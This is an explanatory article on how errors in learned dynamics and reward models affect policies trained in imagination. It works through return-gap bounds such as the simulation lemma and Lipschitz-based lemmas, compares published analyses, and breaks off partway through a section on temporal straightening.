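# Noise and bias in learned rewards: how model errors affect model-based reinforcement learning

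## Training a policy inside learned models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a learned model of the environment, so the system can try out actions on the model's predictions as well as in the real environment. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant in which two learned functions replace the environment during training. A dynamics model predicts the next state and a reward model predicts how good each state and action are, so the update itself does not use the real environment.

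Many researchers call this pair of functions a "world model". *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), notes that the wider AI literature also uses the term more loosely, for general-purpose simulators of many kinds. The system learns from the outputs of both functions, including their errors.

### A robot arm as an example

Suppose a robot arm puts cups on a shelf, and people score each finished placement from 0 to 10. The state is everything the next moment depends on, such as the joint angles, the position of the cup and the layout of the shelf. An action is one motor command. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and training it means adjusting the network's weights.

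The reward is a number that belongs to a state and an action. Here it is zero until the arm lets go of the cup, and at that step it equals the person's score. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards weighted down by the discount factor γ, a number below 1:

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a placement worth 8 points has a return of about 2.9 if it takes 100 steps and about 4.8 if it takes 50, so the discount favours a faster arm. A γ closer to 1 gives more weight to distant rewards and to errors in the predicted future.

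### The training loop

Training starts with transition samples. A human operator or an early policy moves the arm, and a log records triples of state, action and next state. At 20 commands a second, an hour of movement yields 72,000 triples, which nobody has to review. A person then labels placements with rewards and, at 30 seconds each, gets through 120 in an hour.

The next step is to fit both models to these data. Given a state and an action, the dynamics model predicts the next state and the reward model predicts the reward. The two models may share a network or use separate ones. They need not train on the same data, since the dynamics model can also learn from transitions without reward labels.

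The fitted models can now produce imagined rollouts, each starting from a recorded state. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the dynamics model predicts the next state, and the reward model assigns a reward. The predicted state then becomes the next input, so after the first step the models work from predicted states rather than recorded ones. The one-step error is the error in a single prediction from a correct input. This error carries into later predictions, which add their own errors. The result is a return gap, the difference between the policy's return in the real environment and its return in the learned models. Timor and colleagues put a mathematical bound on this gap.

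The policy update uses the rollouts and their rewards. REINFORCE, a classical method, takes the gradient of each action's log-probability and weights it by the return that followed. Actions that preceded high returns become more likely relative to the others. The procedure is attractive because generating thousands of rollouts at this stage takes only computing time.

Finally, the policy runs on the real arm. It no longer behaves like the operator who supplied the first data, so it reaches states that those data did not cover. New transitions and labels from this stage can correct the models in the states the current policy visits. Some systems skip this step and train offline on a fixed dataset, so model errors don't show up until someone runs the finished policy.

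### From Dyna to Dreamer 4

Timor and colleagues trace the approach to Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990. Dyna learns a dynamics model and alternates between updates on real and imagined transitions. The environment supplies a reward with each real transition, so nobody has to label the data.

Michael Janner and colleagues introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO) in 2019. MBPO learns an ensemble of dynamics models and uses them to generate short rollouts that supplement the real data. They tested it on tasks in which simulated bodies walk or run and the simulator computes the reward.

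MuZero, a 2020 DeepMind system, jointly learns dynamics, reward and value (a prediction of future return). It plays board games and Atari games without access to their rules, and according to Zidan and colleagues, its model predicts only the quantities that planning requires. The rewards are game results and scores. Because MuZero uses its model to search ahead before each move, it is closely related to training in imagination but is not a pure case of it.

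The Dreamer systems train the policy on imagined rollouts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, which learns a compact internal state, its dynamics and a predictor for the environment's rewards. Dreamer 3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data, a task that takes an experienced human about 20 minutes. Every agent in the experiment managed it within 100 million environment steps. Experiments that cut off different learning signals in turn showed that Dreamer 3 depended mostly on reconstructing its observations and much less on predicting reward and value.

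In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the Dreamer 4 agent without any interaction with the environment. They fitted a 2-billion-parameter world model to 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. From event annotations in the recordings, they derived sparse yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks and trained a reward model on those rewards. The policy first learned to imitate the human players, then improved by training only on rollouts generated by the world model.

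In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, this policy crafted an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. A policy that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the players crafted an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Imagination training helped most on the hardest milestones, but the policy still could not obtain diamonds reliably.

Half of the training mixture consisted of sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues excluded these sequences from the dynamics loss to avoid "optimistic generations", meaning imagined futures in which things go well too often. Even perfectly accurate recordings would have caused this bias if successes were overrepresented among them.

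Dreamer 4 is the newest Dreamer that Hafner lists on his website. He has since left Google DeepMind and now runs Embo, a robotics company. Embo (2026) announced on 23 November that it had raised $110 million and plans to pretrain a robot model on internet video, finetune it on data from its humanoid robots and train it in imagined scenarios. The announcement contains no results. A separate group backed by the company Reactor released an open reproduction of Dreamer 4 in July, according to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026).

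Other groups have already trained robot policies in imagination. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) improves navigation policies by reinforcement learning inside a world model and reports gains from every starting policy. The world model also serves as the reward function, which avoids the need for labels but presumably removes an independent check on the score. *WoVR+* (2026) tests, in simulation and on real robots, whether imagined interaction alone can improve manipulation policies that turn images and instructions into motor commands.

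Much of the robot work uses world models to evaluate policies, not to train them. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026), a vision-language model scores imagined rollouts of finished policies, and the scores have a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluations. This does not establish that the same scores would be safe to train on, because training, unlike evaluation, changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score.

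### What a reward label costs

In most of the systems above, rewards were recorded with the transitions and took no extra work to collect. Games keep a score, and Minecraft recordings include when a player has made a pickaxe. Some robot tasks also allow this. For example, a scale under a shelf could detect that a cup had been placed there.

A scale cannot measure whether the cup stands neatly or too close to the edge, so a person has to judge that kind of reward. Timor and colleagues name human preference labels and expert evaluation in robotics as cases in which reward samples typically cost more than transitions. They give no prices, but the arm allows a rough estimate. It produces 72,000 transitions an hour, while a rater produces 120 labels. If an hour of robot time and an hour of a rater's time cost the same, one label costs as much as 600 transitions.

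The ratio can shrink because robot time is also expensive. In The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Jim Fan of Nvidia lists time, wear, safety and resets as the bottlenecks of learning on real robots. DreamDojo avoids much of these bottlenecks by pretraining on 44,000 hours of first-person human video.

Video of this kind makes dynamics data even easier to collect. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that it can supervise a dynamics model without manual labels, although it often leaves the actions unobserved. Dreamer 4 needed few recorded actions to fill that gap. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of them. The model still gained 85% of the benefit of the full set of actions by one measure of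 image accuracy, and all of it by another. Rewards that depend on a person's judgment, such as their opinion of a cup on a shelf, have no comparable shortcut. Hafner and colleagues give the difficulty of providing rewards in real time as one reason to avoid online training on physical robots.

Labels also differ in quality. A laboratory can ask one hurried rater for a score or average the scores of five careful raters, so it must choose between many cheap labels and fewer accurate ones.

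### Noise, bias and fitted error

Reward noise is random error with mean zero, drawn separately for each label. A rater who scores the same placement on three days may give it 6, 8 and 7. If the true score is r, each label is r + η, where η is the noise. More labels for the same placement bring the average closer to r.

Reward bias is error that depends on the state, the action or the output, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Suppose a robot's gripper sometimes hides the edge of a shelf from the camera, and raters who cannot see the edge give two points too many. The label is then r + b(s, a), where r is the true reward and b is a fixed function of state s and action a. More raters with the same camera view would make the same mistake.

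Fitted error is the fixed error function left in a reward model after training, whatever its cause. It can come from biased labels, a network too small to represent the true reward, states unlike any in the training data, or noise alone. For example, suppose glass cups deserve a 6 on average but have only four labels: 7, 8, 6 and 7. The raters have no preference for glass, and their errors happened to be mostly upward. A reward model that fits these labels closely will predict 7, one point too high.

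The main difficulty in learning from noisy rewards is that random errors in the labels become fixed errors in the reward model trained on them. Suppose a single label has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If people independently scored 10,000 glass placements, the error in the average would typically be about 0.015 points. But if the reward model overrates glass placements by one point, the average of its scores for 10,000 imagined placements is also one point too high. A policy that can choose which cup to pick up will therefore learn to pick glass.

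The fitted error depends partly on chance, because a different set of four labels would have produced a different error. Once the reward model is trained, every rollout shares the same error, so generating more rollouts cannot reduce it. Collecting more labels for glass cups and refitting the model would help. With 100 labels instead of four, the typical error from noise falls from 0.75 points to 0.15.

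Timor and colleagues treat the two models and the quality of the labels in a single analysis, built around four questions:

- How much of the return gap comes from the dynamics model, and how much from the reward model?
- Which properties of the learned representations, and of the functions that act on them, tighten the bound on that gap?
- How should a fixed budget be split between transitions and reward labels?
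- How well does REINFORCE tolerate noisy or biased rewards, and when are many cheap, noisy labels preferable to fewer accurate ones?

The closest earlier analysis, published by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues in 2018, assumed that the true reward was known, so it could not account for the cost or quality of reward labels. Timor and colleagues describe reward error in two ways, as noise drawn independently at each step and as a fixed function of state and action. When people score every rollout directly, their errors may be close to the first kind. A trained reward model's errors are of the second kind, even if the only errors in its labels were noise.

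## How model errors turn into errors in return

The two models make their errors one step at a time, but the policy learns from returns, which add up many steps. Suppose at first that the dynamics model is perfect. An imagined rollout then visits exactly the states that the real trajectory would visit, and only the scores are wrong. If the reward model is off by at most ε_rew at every step, the error at step t enters the return with weight γᵗ, and the total is at most

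ε_rew(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_rew/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Each reward error counts once, at the step where it happens, and has no effect on the rest of the rollout.

An error in the dynamics model lasts longer than an error in the reward model. If the dynamics model predicts a gripper position two millimetres too far to the left, the reward model scores that wrong position, the policy chooses an action for it, and the next prediction starts from it. A single error can change every later reward, even if the dynamics model makes no others.

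### The simulation lemma

The standard result on this subject is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it to work out how many steps a learner needs in an unknown environment before it acts almost optimally. The lemma compares the same policy in two versions of a problem with finitely many states, the real one and a learned one. Let ε_R be the largest reward error. For any state and action, add up the absolute differences between the true and the predicted probabilities of all next states, and let ε_T be the largest such sum, which lies between 0 and 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected returns from any starting state differ by at most

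ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual proof, which looks only one step ahead. Let D be the largest difference in expected return over all states. The reward at the current step contributes at most ε_R. The learned model then puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and each misplaced unit of probability costs at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. Whatever error remains in the rest of the trajectory is at most D again, one step later. So

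D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma.

The dynamics term contains the square of 1/(1 − γ), and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this that reward error is not severe compared to dynamics error. For γ = 0.9, the coefficients are 10 for reward error and 45 for dynamics error, but they multiply different quantities. A reward model that is wrong by 0.5 adds more to this bound than a dynamics model that misplaces 1% of the probability. The comparison also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the version that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses, rewards run up to R_max and the dynamics term is proportional to R_max.

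The lemma can also give absurdly large numbers. With γ = 0.99, no reward error and ε_T = 0.1, it allows a difference of 495, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the one-step recursion, which lets the model misplace another 5% of the probability at every step, without limit. After 20 steps it would have misplaced all of it, and the recursion would still go on adding. They instead follow the overlap, the share of probability on which the real and the learned version still agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to the bound

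1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

In the example, this bound is about 83. No bound based on ε_R and ε_T alone can be tighter, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that attains it exactly. In their case, the real environment stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the learned model has a 5% chance at each step of moving to a state with reward 0. For small errors, their bound is nearly the same as the original lemma's.

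Neither version is much use for a robot arm, because ε_T ignores how far apart two states are. If a deterministic model predicts a gripper position that is wrong by a tenth of a millimetre, ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, as it would for an error of a metre. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure dynamics error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Between two deterministic predictions, this is the distance between the predicted states. A bound based on this distance must also account for how much a small displacement can affect later states and rewards, and Lipschitz constants limit that effect.

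### Following one error through a rollout

Timor and colleagues work with a deterministic environment, where the true next state is f(s, a) and the true reward is r(s, a). The policy chooses the action π(s). The learned versions of f and r are f̂ and r̂. The one-step error ε_dyn is the largest distance between f̂(s, a) and f(s, a) over all states and actions, and ε_rew is the largest difference between r̂(s, a) and r(s, a).

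The functions f, r and π have Lipschitz constants L_f, L_r and L_π. If L_π = 0.5, for example, two states one unit apart lead to actions at most half a unit apart. For f and r, the distance between two inputs is the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions.

The proof compares two runs of the same policy from the same starting state, one in the real environment and one in the learned models. The real states and actions are s_t and a_t, the imagined ones are ŝ_t and â_t, and d_t is the distance between s_t and ŝ_t. The proof has three steps.

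The rewards at step t differ for two reasons, which one can separate by adding and subtracting r(ŝ_t, â_t), the true reward at the imagined state:

r(s_t, a_t) − r̂(ŝ_t, â_t) = [r(s_t, a_t) − r(ŝ_t, â_t)] + [r(ŝ_t, â_t) − r̂(ŝ_t, â_t)].

The last bracket is the reward model's error, which is at most ε_rew. The bracket before it is the difference in true reward between two state-action pairs. Their states are d_t apart and their actions are at most L_π·d_t apart, so this difference is at most L_r(1 + L_π)d_t.

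Next comes the drift d_t. It starts at zero. At each step, the existing drift passes through the true dynamics and the dynamics model adds a fresh one-step error:

d_{t+1} ≤ L_f(1 + L_π)d_t + ε_dyn.

Let K stand for L_f(1 + L_π), the largest factor by which one round of policy and dynamics can stretch a displacement. Then d₁ ≤ ε_dyn, d₂ ≤ (1 + K)ε_dyn, and by induction

d_t ≤ ε_dyn(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵗ⁻¹).

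In the induction step, multiplying the sum for step t by K and adding ε_dyn gives the sum for step t + 1.

The remaining step is to discount the drift and add it up. It is easiest to do this one fresh error at a time. The error from the prediction at step j first displaces the state at step j + 1, where the discount weight is γʲ⁺¹. One step later it has grown or shrunk by at most K while the weight has fallen by γ, and so on. Its total weight is therefore at most

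γʲ⁺¹(1 + γK + (γK)² + …) = γʲ⁺¹/(1 − γK),

which is finite only if γK < 1. Adding this up over all j gives γ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), and multiplying by L_r(1 + L_π) converts displacement into reward. The complete result, Lemma 1 in *On Training in Imagination*, is

return gap ≤ ε_rew · 1/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π)/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))),

on the condition that γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1. In words, discounting has to shrink the weight of a displacement faster than the policy and the dynamics can enlarge the displacement itself. Where they cannot guarantee this, the series diverges and the lemma gives no bound at all, which the next section takes up.

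Take γ = 0.9, L_f = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1. The reward coefficient is 1/0.1 = 10. For the dynamics coefficient, K = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and γK = 0.675, so it is

0.9 × 1 × 1.5/(0.1 × 0.325) ≈ 41.5.

With a reward error of 0.1 and a one-step dynamics error of 0.01, the return gap is at most 1 + 0.415, or about 1.4.

If L_f rises by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, the reward coefficient stays at 10 but the dynamics coefficient grows almost sixfold, to about 245. K rises from 0.75 to 1.05, so each step can now enlarge a displacement by 5%. At K = 0.75 the drift never exceeds four one-step errors, however long the rollout, but at K = 1.05 it can reach 12.6 after ten steps and 33 after twenty. Discounting still outweighs this growth because γK is 0.945, just below 1, but the factor 1 − γK in the denominator falls from 0.325 to 0.055, which is why the dynamics coefficient grows so much.

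As with the simulation lemma, the reward and dynamics errors have different units, so their coefficients don't show that a dynamics error is 4 or 25 times as serious as a reward error. Switching from centimetres to millimetres for states and actions makes ε_dyn ten times as large and makes L_r, and with it the dynamics coefficient, ten times smaller. Only the products of each error and its coefficient are comparable, and here they are 1 for the reward model and 0.415 for the dynamics model.

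### Constants of the environment or of the models

Timor and colleagues present their result as a reason to learn models with small Lipschitz constants, but the constants in their printed proof are those of the true dynamics and the true reward. This matters for applying the advice, because a designer can control the smoothness of the learned model but not that of the environment.

The gap in the argument is easy to close. In the split of the reward difference, add and subtract the learned reward at the real state instead of the true reward at the imagined state:

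r(s_t, a_t) − r̂(ŝ_t, â_t) = [r(s_t, a_t) − r̂(s_t, a_t)] + [r̂(s_t, a_t) − r̂(ŝ_t, â_t)].

The first bracket is now the reward model's own error, which is still at most ε_rew, and the second is the difference between the learned reward at two points. If f and f̂ are treated the same way in the drift, the rest of the proof is unchanged, and the bound has the same form with the Lipschitz constants of f̂ and r̂ in place of those of f and r. Both versions hold, so one may use whichever constants are smaller. Asadi and colleagues made the same change for the dynamics in 2018, and their theorem uses the smaller of the two constants.

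Another advantage of the reversed version is that it involves the models' errors only at the states and actions of the real trajectory, where one can check a prediction against what happened. The printed version involves their errors along the imagined trajectory, which may contain states that the arm cannot reach and that no rater has seen.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, replace the worst-case error with an average. They assume a known reward. Their bound on the return gap is the average one-step error over the states that the policy visits in the real environment, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) and by the Lipschitz constant of the expected return in the learned model. An average is much easier to estimate from data than a maximum over all states, but it must be taken over the states that this particular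 policy visits. If the data come from an earlier policy, Luo and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the difference between the two policies and contains the square of γ/(1 − γ), which is 81 for γ = 0.9.

### From a fixed policy to the chosen one

The bound so far limits the error in the models' predicted return for a fixed policy. Training, however, searches for the policy with the highest return in the models, so the important quantity is how much worse that policy performs in the real environment than the best available one.

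Let Δ be the largest return gap of any policy in the class that training searches. Let π* be the policy in that class with the highest real return and π̂ the one with the highest return in the models. The loss from choosing π̂ is the sum of three differences:

- the real return of π* minus its return in the models, at most Δ
- the return of π* in the models minus that of π̂ in the models, at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy there
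- the return of π̂ in the models minus its real return, at most Δ.

The loss is therefore at most 2Δ. Lobel and Parr give this argument for the simulation lemma, and it also works with Lemma 1 if L_π is a Lipschitz constant for every policy in the class. In the example above, Δ is at most 1.415, so the chosen policy loses at most 2.83. If training stops before it finds the best policy in the models, the bound increases by the chosen policy's shortfall in the models.

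A small example shows how the loss can come close to 2Δ. One policy has a real return of 10 and another has 8.1. The models underestimate the better policy's return by 1 and overestimate the worse one's by 1, so the imagined returns are 9 and 9.1. Training picks the worse policy and loses 1.9, although neither imagined return is off by more than 1.

For the same reason, Δ has to cover every policy that the search could end up with, not just the one that collected the data. The search favours policies whose returns the models overestimate, such as the one that always picks glass cups.

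But a large return gap may do no harm. If a reward model adds one point at every step of a task that never ends, then for γ = 0.9 every policy's return is 10 points too high. The policies' ranking is unchanged, so training still picks the best one, although the 2Δ bound would allow a loss of 20 points. Errors cause a loss only when they affect some policies' returns more than others', and neither the simulation lemma nor Lemma 1 distinguishes such errors from uniform ones.

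### How new the decomposition is

According to Timor and colleagues, earlier bounds of this type do not give dynamics error and reward error separate coefficients that one can control independently. They compare their lemma mainly with the work of Asadi and colleagues, where the description fits, since the reward there is known. The dynamics term of Lemma 1 is essentially the 2018 bound with the policy written out explicitly. Asadi and colleagues treat the case of a single action and a reward that depends only on the state, and obtain

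γK_R Δ_T/((1 − γ)(1 − γK̄)),

where Δ_T is the one-step error in Wasserstein distance, K_R the Lipschitz constant of the reward and K̄ that of the dynamics. Put L_r(1 + L_π) for K_R and L_f(1 + L_π) for K̄, and the coefficient is that of Timor and colleagues. The 2018 bound also covers some random environments, which Lemma 1 does not.

But the original simulation lemma already had a separate term for reward error, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) breaks the gap down further, into transition and reward errors at each step. A closer precedent is the work of Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*. A DeepMDP is a model that compresses observations into a small internal state and learns to predict both the reward and the next internal state. It has one loss for each of the two predictions. If L_R and L_P are the largest values of the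 reward loss and the transition loss, the return gap is at most

(L_R + γK_V L_P)/(1 − γ).

K_V is the Lipschitz constant of the expected return in the learned model. Gelada and colleagues also show that it is at most K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R and K_P are the constants of the learned reward and the learned dynamics under the policy, as long as γK_P < 1. For a policy with constant L_π, these are at most L_r(1 + L_π) and L_f(1 + L_π). Substituting them gives

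L_R/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)L_P/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))).

These are the two coefficients of Lemma 1, but they come from work published seven years earlier and use the constants of the learned models, which are the ones a designer can influence. Gelada and colleagues do not write the formula in this form, but it follows from their results by substitution. They also allow random transitions, and they prove a version that uses the average losses over the states the policy visits instead of the largest losses. Timor and colleagues do not cite this work.

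| Analysis | Reward | Measure of dynamics error | Lipschitz constants used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Singh | learned | difference in next-state probabilities | none |
| Asadi and colleagues | known | largest Wasserstein distance | smaller of true and learned dynamics; true reward |
| Luo and colleagues | known | average distance on real states | return in the learned model |
| Gelada and colleagues | learned | largest or average Wasserstein distance | learned dynamics and reward |
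| Timor and colleagues | learned | largest distance | true dynamics and reward |

The decomposition is therefore not new. Lemma 1 is useful mainly because it states the policy's constant separately and has a short, elementary proof. The more original step comes afterwards, when Timor and colleagues use the two coefficients to divide a budget between transitions and reward labels.

### How loose the bound is

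Timor and colleagues computed both sides of the inequality for 525 test configurations and divided the actual return gap by the bound. Each configuration consists of an environment, a policy and a pair of models made by perturbing the true dynamics and reward. A ratio above 1 would violate the lemma, and a ratio far below 1 means the bound is much too large.

In 150 synthetic configurations, the dynamics and the reward are Lipschitz everywhere, so the lemma's assumptions hold by construction. The other 375 are linear-quadratic control problems, in which the next state is a linear function of state and action and the reward is quadratic. A quadratic function gets steeper without limit, so it has no overall Lipschitz constant. Timor and colleagues confined the rollouts to a bounded region and used the constant for that region.

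| | Configurations | Median ratio | Bound too large by (median) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic | 375 | 0.034 | 29 times | 0.999 |
| Synthetic | 150 | 0.0035 | 286 times | 0.9995 |

No configuration violated the bound. This supports the correctness of the algebra and the code, but it is weak evidence for anything else, because a correct theorem cannot fail where its assumptions hold. The test is more informative about how loose the bound is, which varies enormously. About two thirds of the synthetic configurations have ratios below 0.01, while most of the others come within a factor of two of the bound. The median of 286 therefore describes only the larger group.

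Some of the looseness arises because a Lipschitz constant is the largest stretch anywhere, while a typical trajectory spends most of its time where the functions stretch less. The rest comes from taking absolute values at every step, which rules out cancellation between errors in opposite directions. Both effects disappear when the state and action are single numbers, the dynamics, reward and policy are increasing linear functions, the dynamics and reward each weight the state and action equally, and each model is too high by a constant amount. Every displacement is then multiplied by exactly K, every error points the same way, and the return gap equals the bound. Asadi and colleagues also found their bounds tight for linear dynamics and rewards.

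Reward errors add up in the return when they have the same sign and partly cancel when their signs vary. For γ = 0.9, a reward that is 0.1 too high at every step makes the return 1 too high, the most that the reward term of the bound allows. If the error at each step is instead drawn independently with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the error in the return has a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1 − γ²), or about 0.23. A trained reward model lies somewhere between these cases, depending on whether its errors keep the same sign along the states that the policy visits.

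The bound therefore predicts the return gap poorly. In the worked example it was about 1.4, but if the bound were as loose there as in the median linear-quadratic problem, the actual gap would be about 0.05. The two model errors and the Lipschitz constants alone are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the actual gap.

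## What smoothness buys, and when the bound fails

Corollary 1 of Timor and colleagues describes how the three Lipschitz constants in Lemma 1 affect the bound. As long as γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1, raising L_f, L_r or L_π never lowers the coefficient of the dynamics error. If ε_dyn and ε_rew stay fixed, lowering any of them can therefore tighten the bound and never loosens it.

In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, L_f = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1, the dynamics coefficient was 41.5. Halving L_f lowers it to 20.4, halving L_r to 20.8, and halving L_π to 25.7. Since the bound also holds with the constants of the learned models, a designer can try to lower the coefficient by training smoother networks or choosing a different state representation.

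### Smoothness against accuracy

The corollary holds the one-step errors fixed, but Timor and colleagues warn that a representation with lower constants may have a larger ε_dyn. In the example, halving L_f tightens the bound only if ε_dyn grows by less than a factor of about two.

The error can grow by much more in a collision. Suppose the robot arm carries a cup towards the shelf at 1 metre per second. If the base of the cup is a millimetre above the top of the board, the cup passes over the edge and keeps its speed, but if it is a millimetre below, the cup hits the edge and stops. In metres and metres per second, these two states are 0.002 apart and their next states are at least 1 apart, so the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of at least 500.

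A learned model with constant L can separate its two predictions by at most 0.002L. By the triangle inequality, it must be wrong by at least (1 − 0.002L)/2 in one of the two states. For L = 1 this is 0.499 metres per second. The best such a model can do is predict that both cups continue at about half speed, which neither does. Even for cups one centimetre above and one centimetre below the top of the board, the error is at least 0.49 metres per second for one of them. A constant of 100 could confine the error to within 5 millimetres of the edge, but then γL_f(1 + L_π) is far above 1. Because ε_dyn is a maximum, one such edge determines its value for the whole state space.

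Asadi and colleagues tested this trade-off in 2018 on the control tasks Cart Pole and Pendulum. They trained neural dynamics models on 15,000 transitions for Cart Pole and 10,000 for Pendulum, keeping the network's weights below a limit k. For each k in Cart Pole, they trained 20 models and chose the one with the median validation error. They then trained a policy on long rollouts from that model, scored with the environment's true reward, and tested the policy in the actual task. An intermediate k gave the best policies in both tasks.

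One would expect this if a tight limit prevents the model from fitting the data and a loose one lets errors grow along the rollout. But both tasks are small, and the experiment used the true reward, so it provides no evidence about smooth reward models.

Limiting individual weights controls a network's Lipschitz constant only indirectly, because the constants of successive layers multiply. Spectral normalization, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, constrains each layer as a whole by dividing its weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If every matrix then has norm 1 and the activation functions don't increase distances, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A dynamics model constrained this way would have the half-speed problem at the edge of the shelf.

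### How much the condition demands

The condition γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1 is hard to meet at the discount factors that long tasks need. For an arm whose command shifts its position, s′ = s + a, L_f is 1. With γ = 0.99, L_π must then be below 1/0.99 − 1, or about 0.01. When the gripper is 10 centimetres further from its target, the policy can change its command by only about a millimetre. A policy that corrects as strongly as this limit allows removes about 1% of the remaining distance per step and, at 20 commands a second, takes about 3.4 seconds to halve it. If L_f exceeds 1/0.99, or about 1.0101, the condition fails for every policy, even one that always gives the same command.

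Timor and colleagues tested their budget formula on 30 linear-quadratic problems that stay far below this limit. In these problems, γ is 0.8, L_f is about 0.28 and L_π is at most 0.001, so the product γL_f(1 + L_π) is about 0.23. However, the policies hardly react to the state. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the product is 1 or more.

The condition can fail even when the policy keeps the real system stable, and its failure does not mean that the return gap is large.

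### Feedback and the closed loop

Consider a system with s′ = 1.2s + a, which drifts away from zero by 20% per step if left alone. The policy a = −0.7s pushes it back. Here L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so for γ = 0.95

γL_f(1 + L_π) = 0.95 × 1.2 × 1.7 ≈ 1.94,

and Lemma 1 gives no bound. But substituting the policy into the dynamics gives s′ = 0.5s, so every displacement halves at each step.

A Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the policy reacts, but not in which direction. The policy a = +0.7s also has L_π = 0.7, and under it the system does diverge, since s′ = 1.9s. A bound that contains only L_f and L_π must hold for both policies.

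Timor and colleagues do not derive a version with feedback, but it takes only a small change to their induction. Let F(s) = f(s, π(s)) be the closed loop, the map from one state to the next with the policy built in, and let C be its Lipschitz constant. Splitting the drift as before gives

d_{t+1} ≤ |F(s_t) − F(ŝ_t)| + ε_dyn ≤ C·d_t + ε_dyn.

With C in place of L_f(1 + L_π), the same induction gives d_t ≤ ε_dyn(1 + C + … + Cᵗ⁻¹). Let ρ be the Lipschitz constant of r(s, π(s)), the reward with the policy built in. Discounting and adding up as in Lemma 1 then gives

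return gap ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γρ/((1 − γ)(1 − γC)), if γC < 1.

C is at most L_f(1 + L_π) and ρ is at most L_r(1 + L_π), so this bound is never worse than Lemma 1.

In the example, C = 0.5 and γC = 0.475. With the reward −|s|, ρ is 1 and the dynamics coefficient is 0.95/(0.05 × 0.525), or about 36.2. Suppose the learned model predicts every next state 0.01 too high, and the real and imagined runs both start at zero. The real state stays at zero, the imagined state drifts towards 0.02, and the return gap is 0.362, which equals the bound.

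The corrected formula has the same form as Gelada and colleagues' DeepMDP result, in which the constants already include the policy. Their more general bound does not require contraction and needs only K_V, the Lipschitz constant of the expected return in the learned model. In the example, K_V is 1/0.525, which again gives a coefficient of 36.2. This suggests that limiting the slope of the value function would act more directly on the return gap than limiting the slope of the dynamics model. But a learned value network only approximates the expected return, so a smooth network does not guarantee a small K_V.

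C has two limitations. It applies to a single policy, but the 2Δ argument of the previous section needs a bound for every policy that training might choose, including those that destabilize the system. C can also exceed 1 for a stable arm, because a velocity error may grow into a larger position error before the controller removes it. If a displacement is never more than Mqᵏ times its original size after k steps, with γq < 1, then M/(1 − γq) can replace 1/(1 − γC).

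### Temporal straightening

Timor and colleagues also relate smoothness to a training method for latent world models, which encode each observation as a vector and predict the next vector. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses such a model. The planner adjusts a sequence of actions by gradient descent until the predicted final vector is close to the vector of a goal image. If latent trajectories curve, the straight-line distance to the goal is a poor measure of how many steps remain, and gradient descent can get stuck.

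Temporal straightening adds a curvature loss to the prediction loss. Let θ be the angle between two consecutive latent steps, z_{t+1} − z_t and z_{t+2} − z_{t+1}. The curvature loss is 1 − cos θ, which is zero when the two steps point the same way.

Wang and colleagues analyse linear dynamics z′ = Az + Ba, in which A is within ε of the identity matrix. The speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of the planning objective. For a plan of H steps this ratio is at most

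κ(B)² · ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))²⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾,

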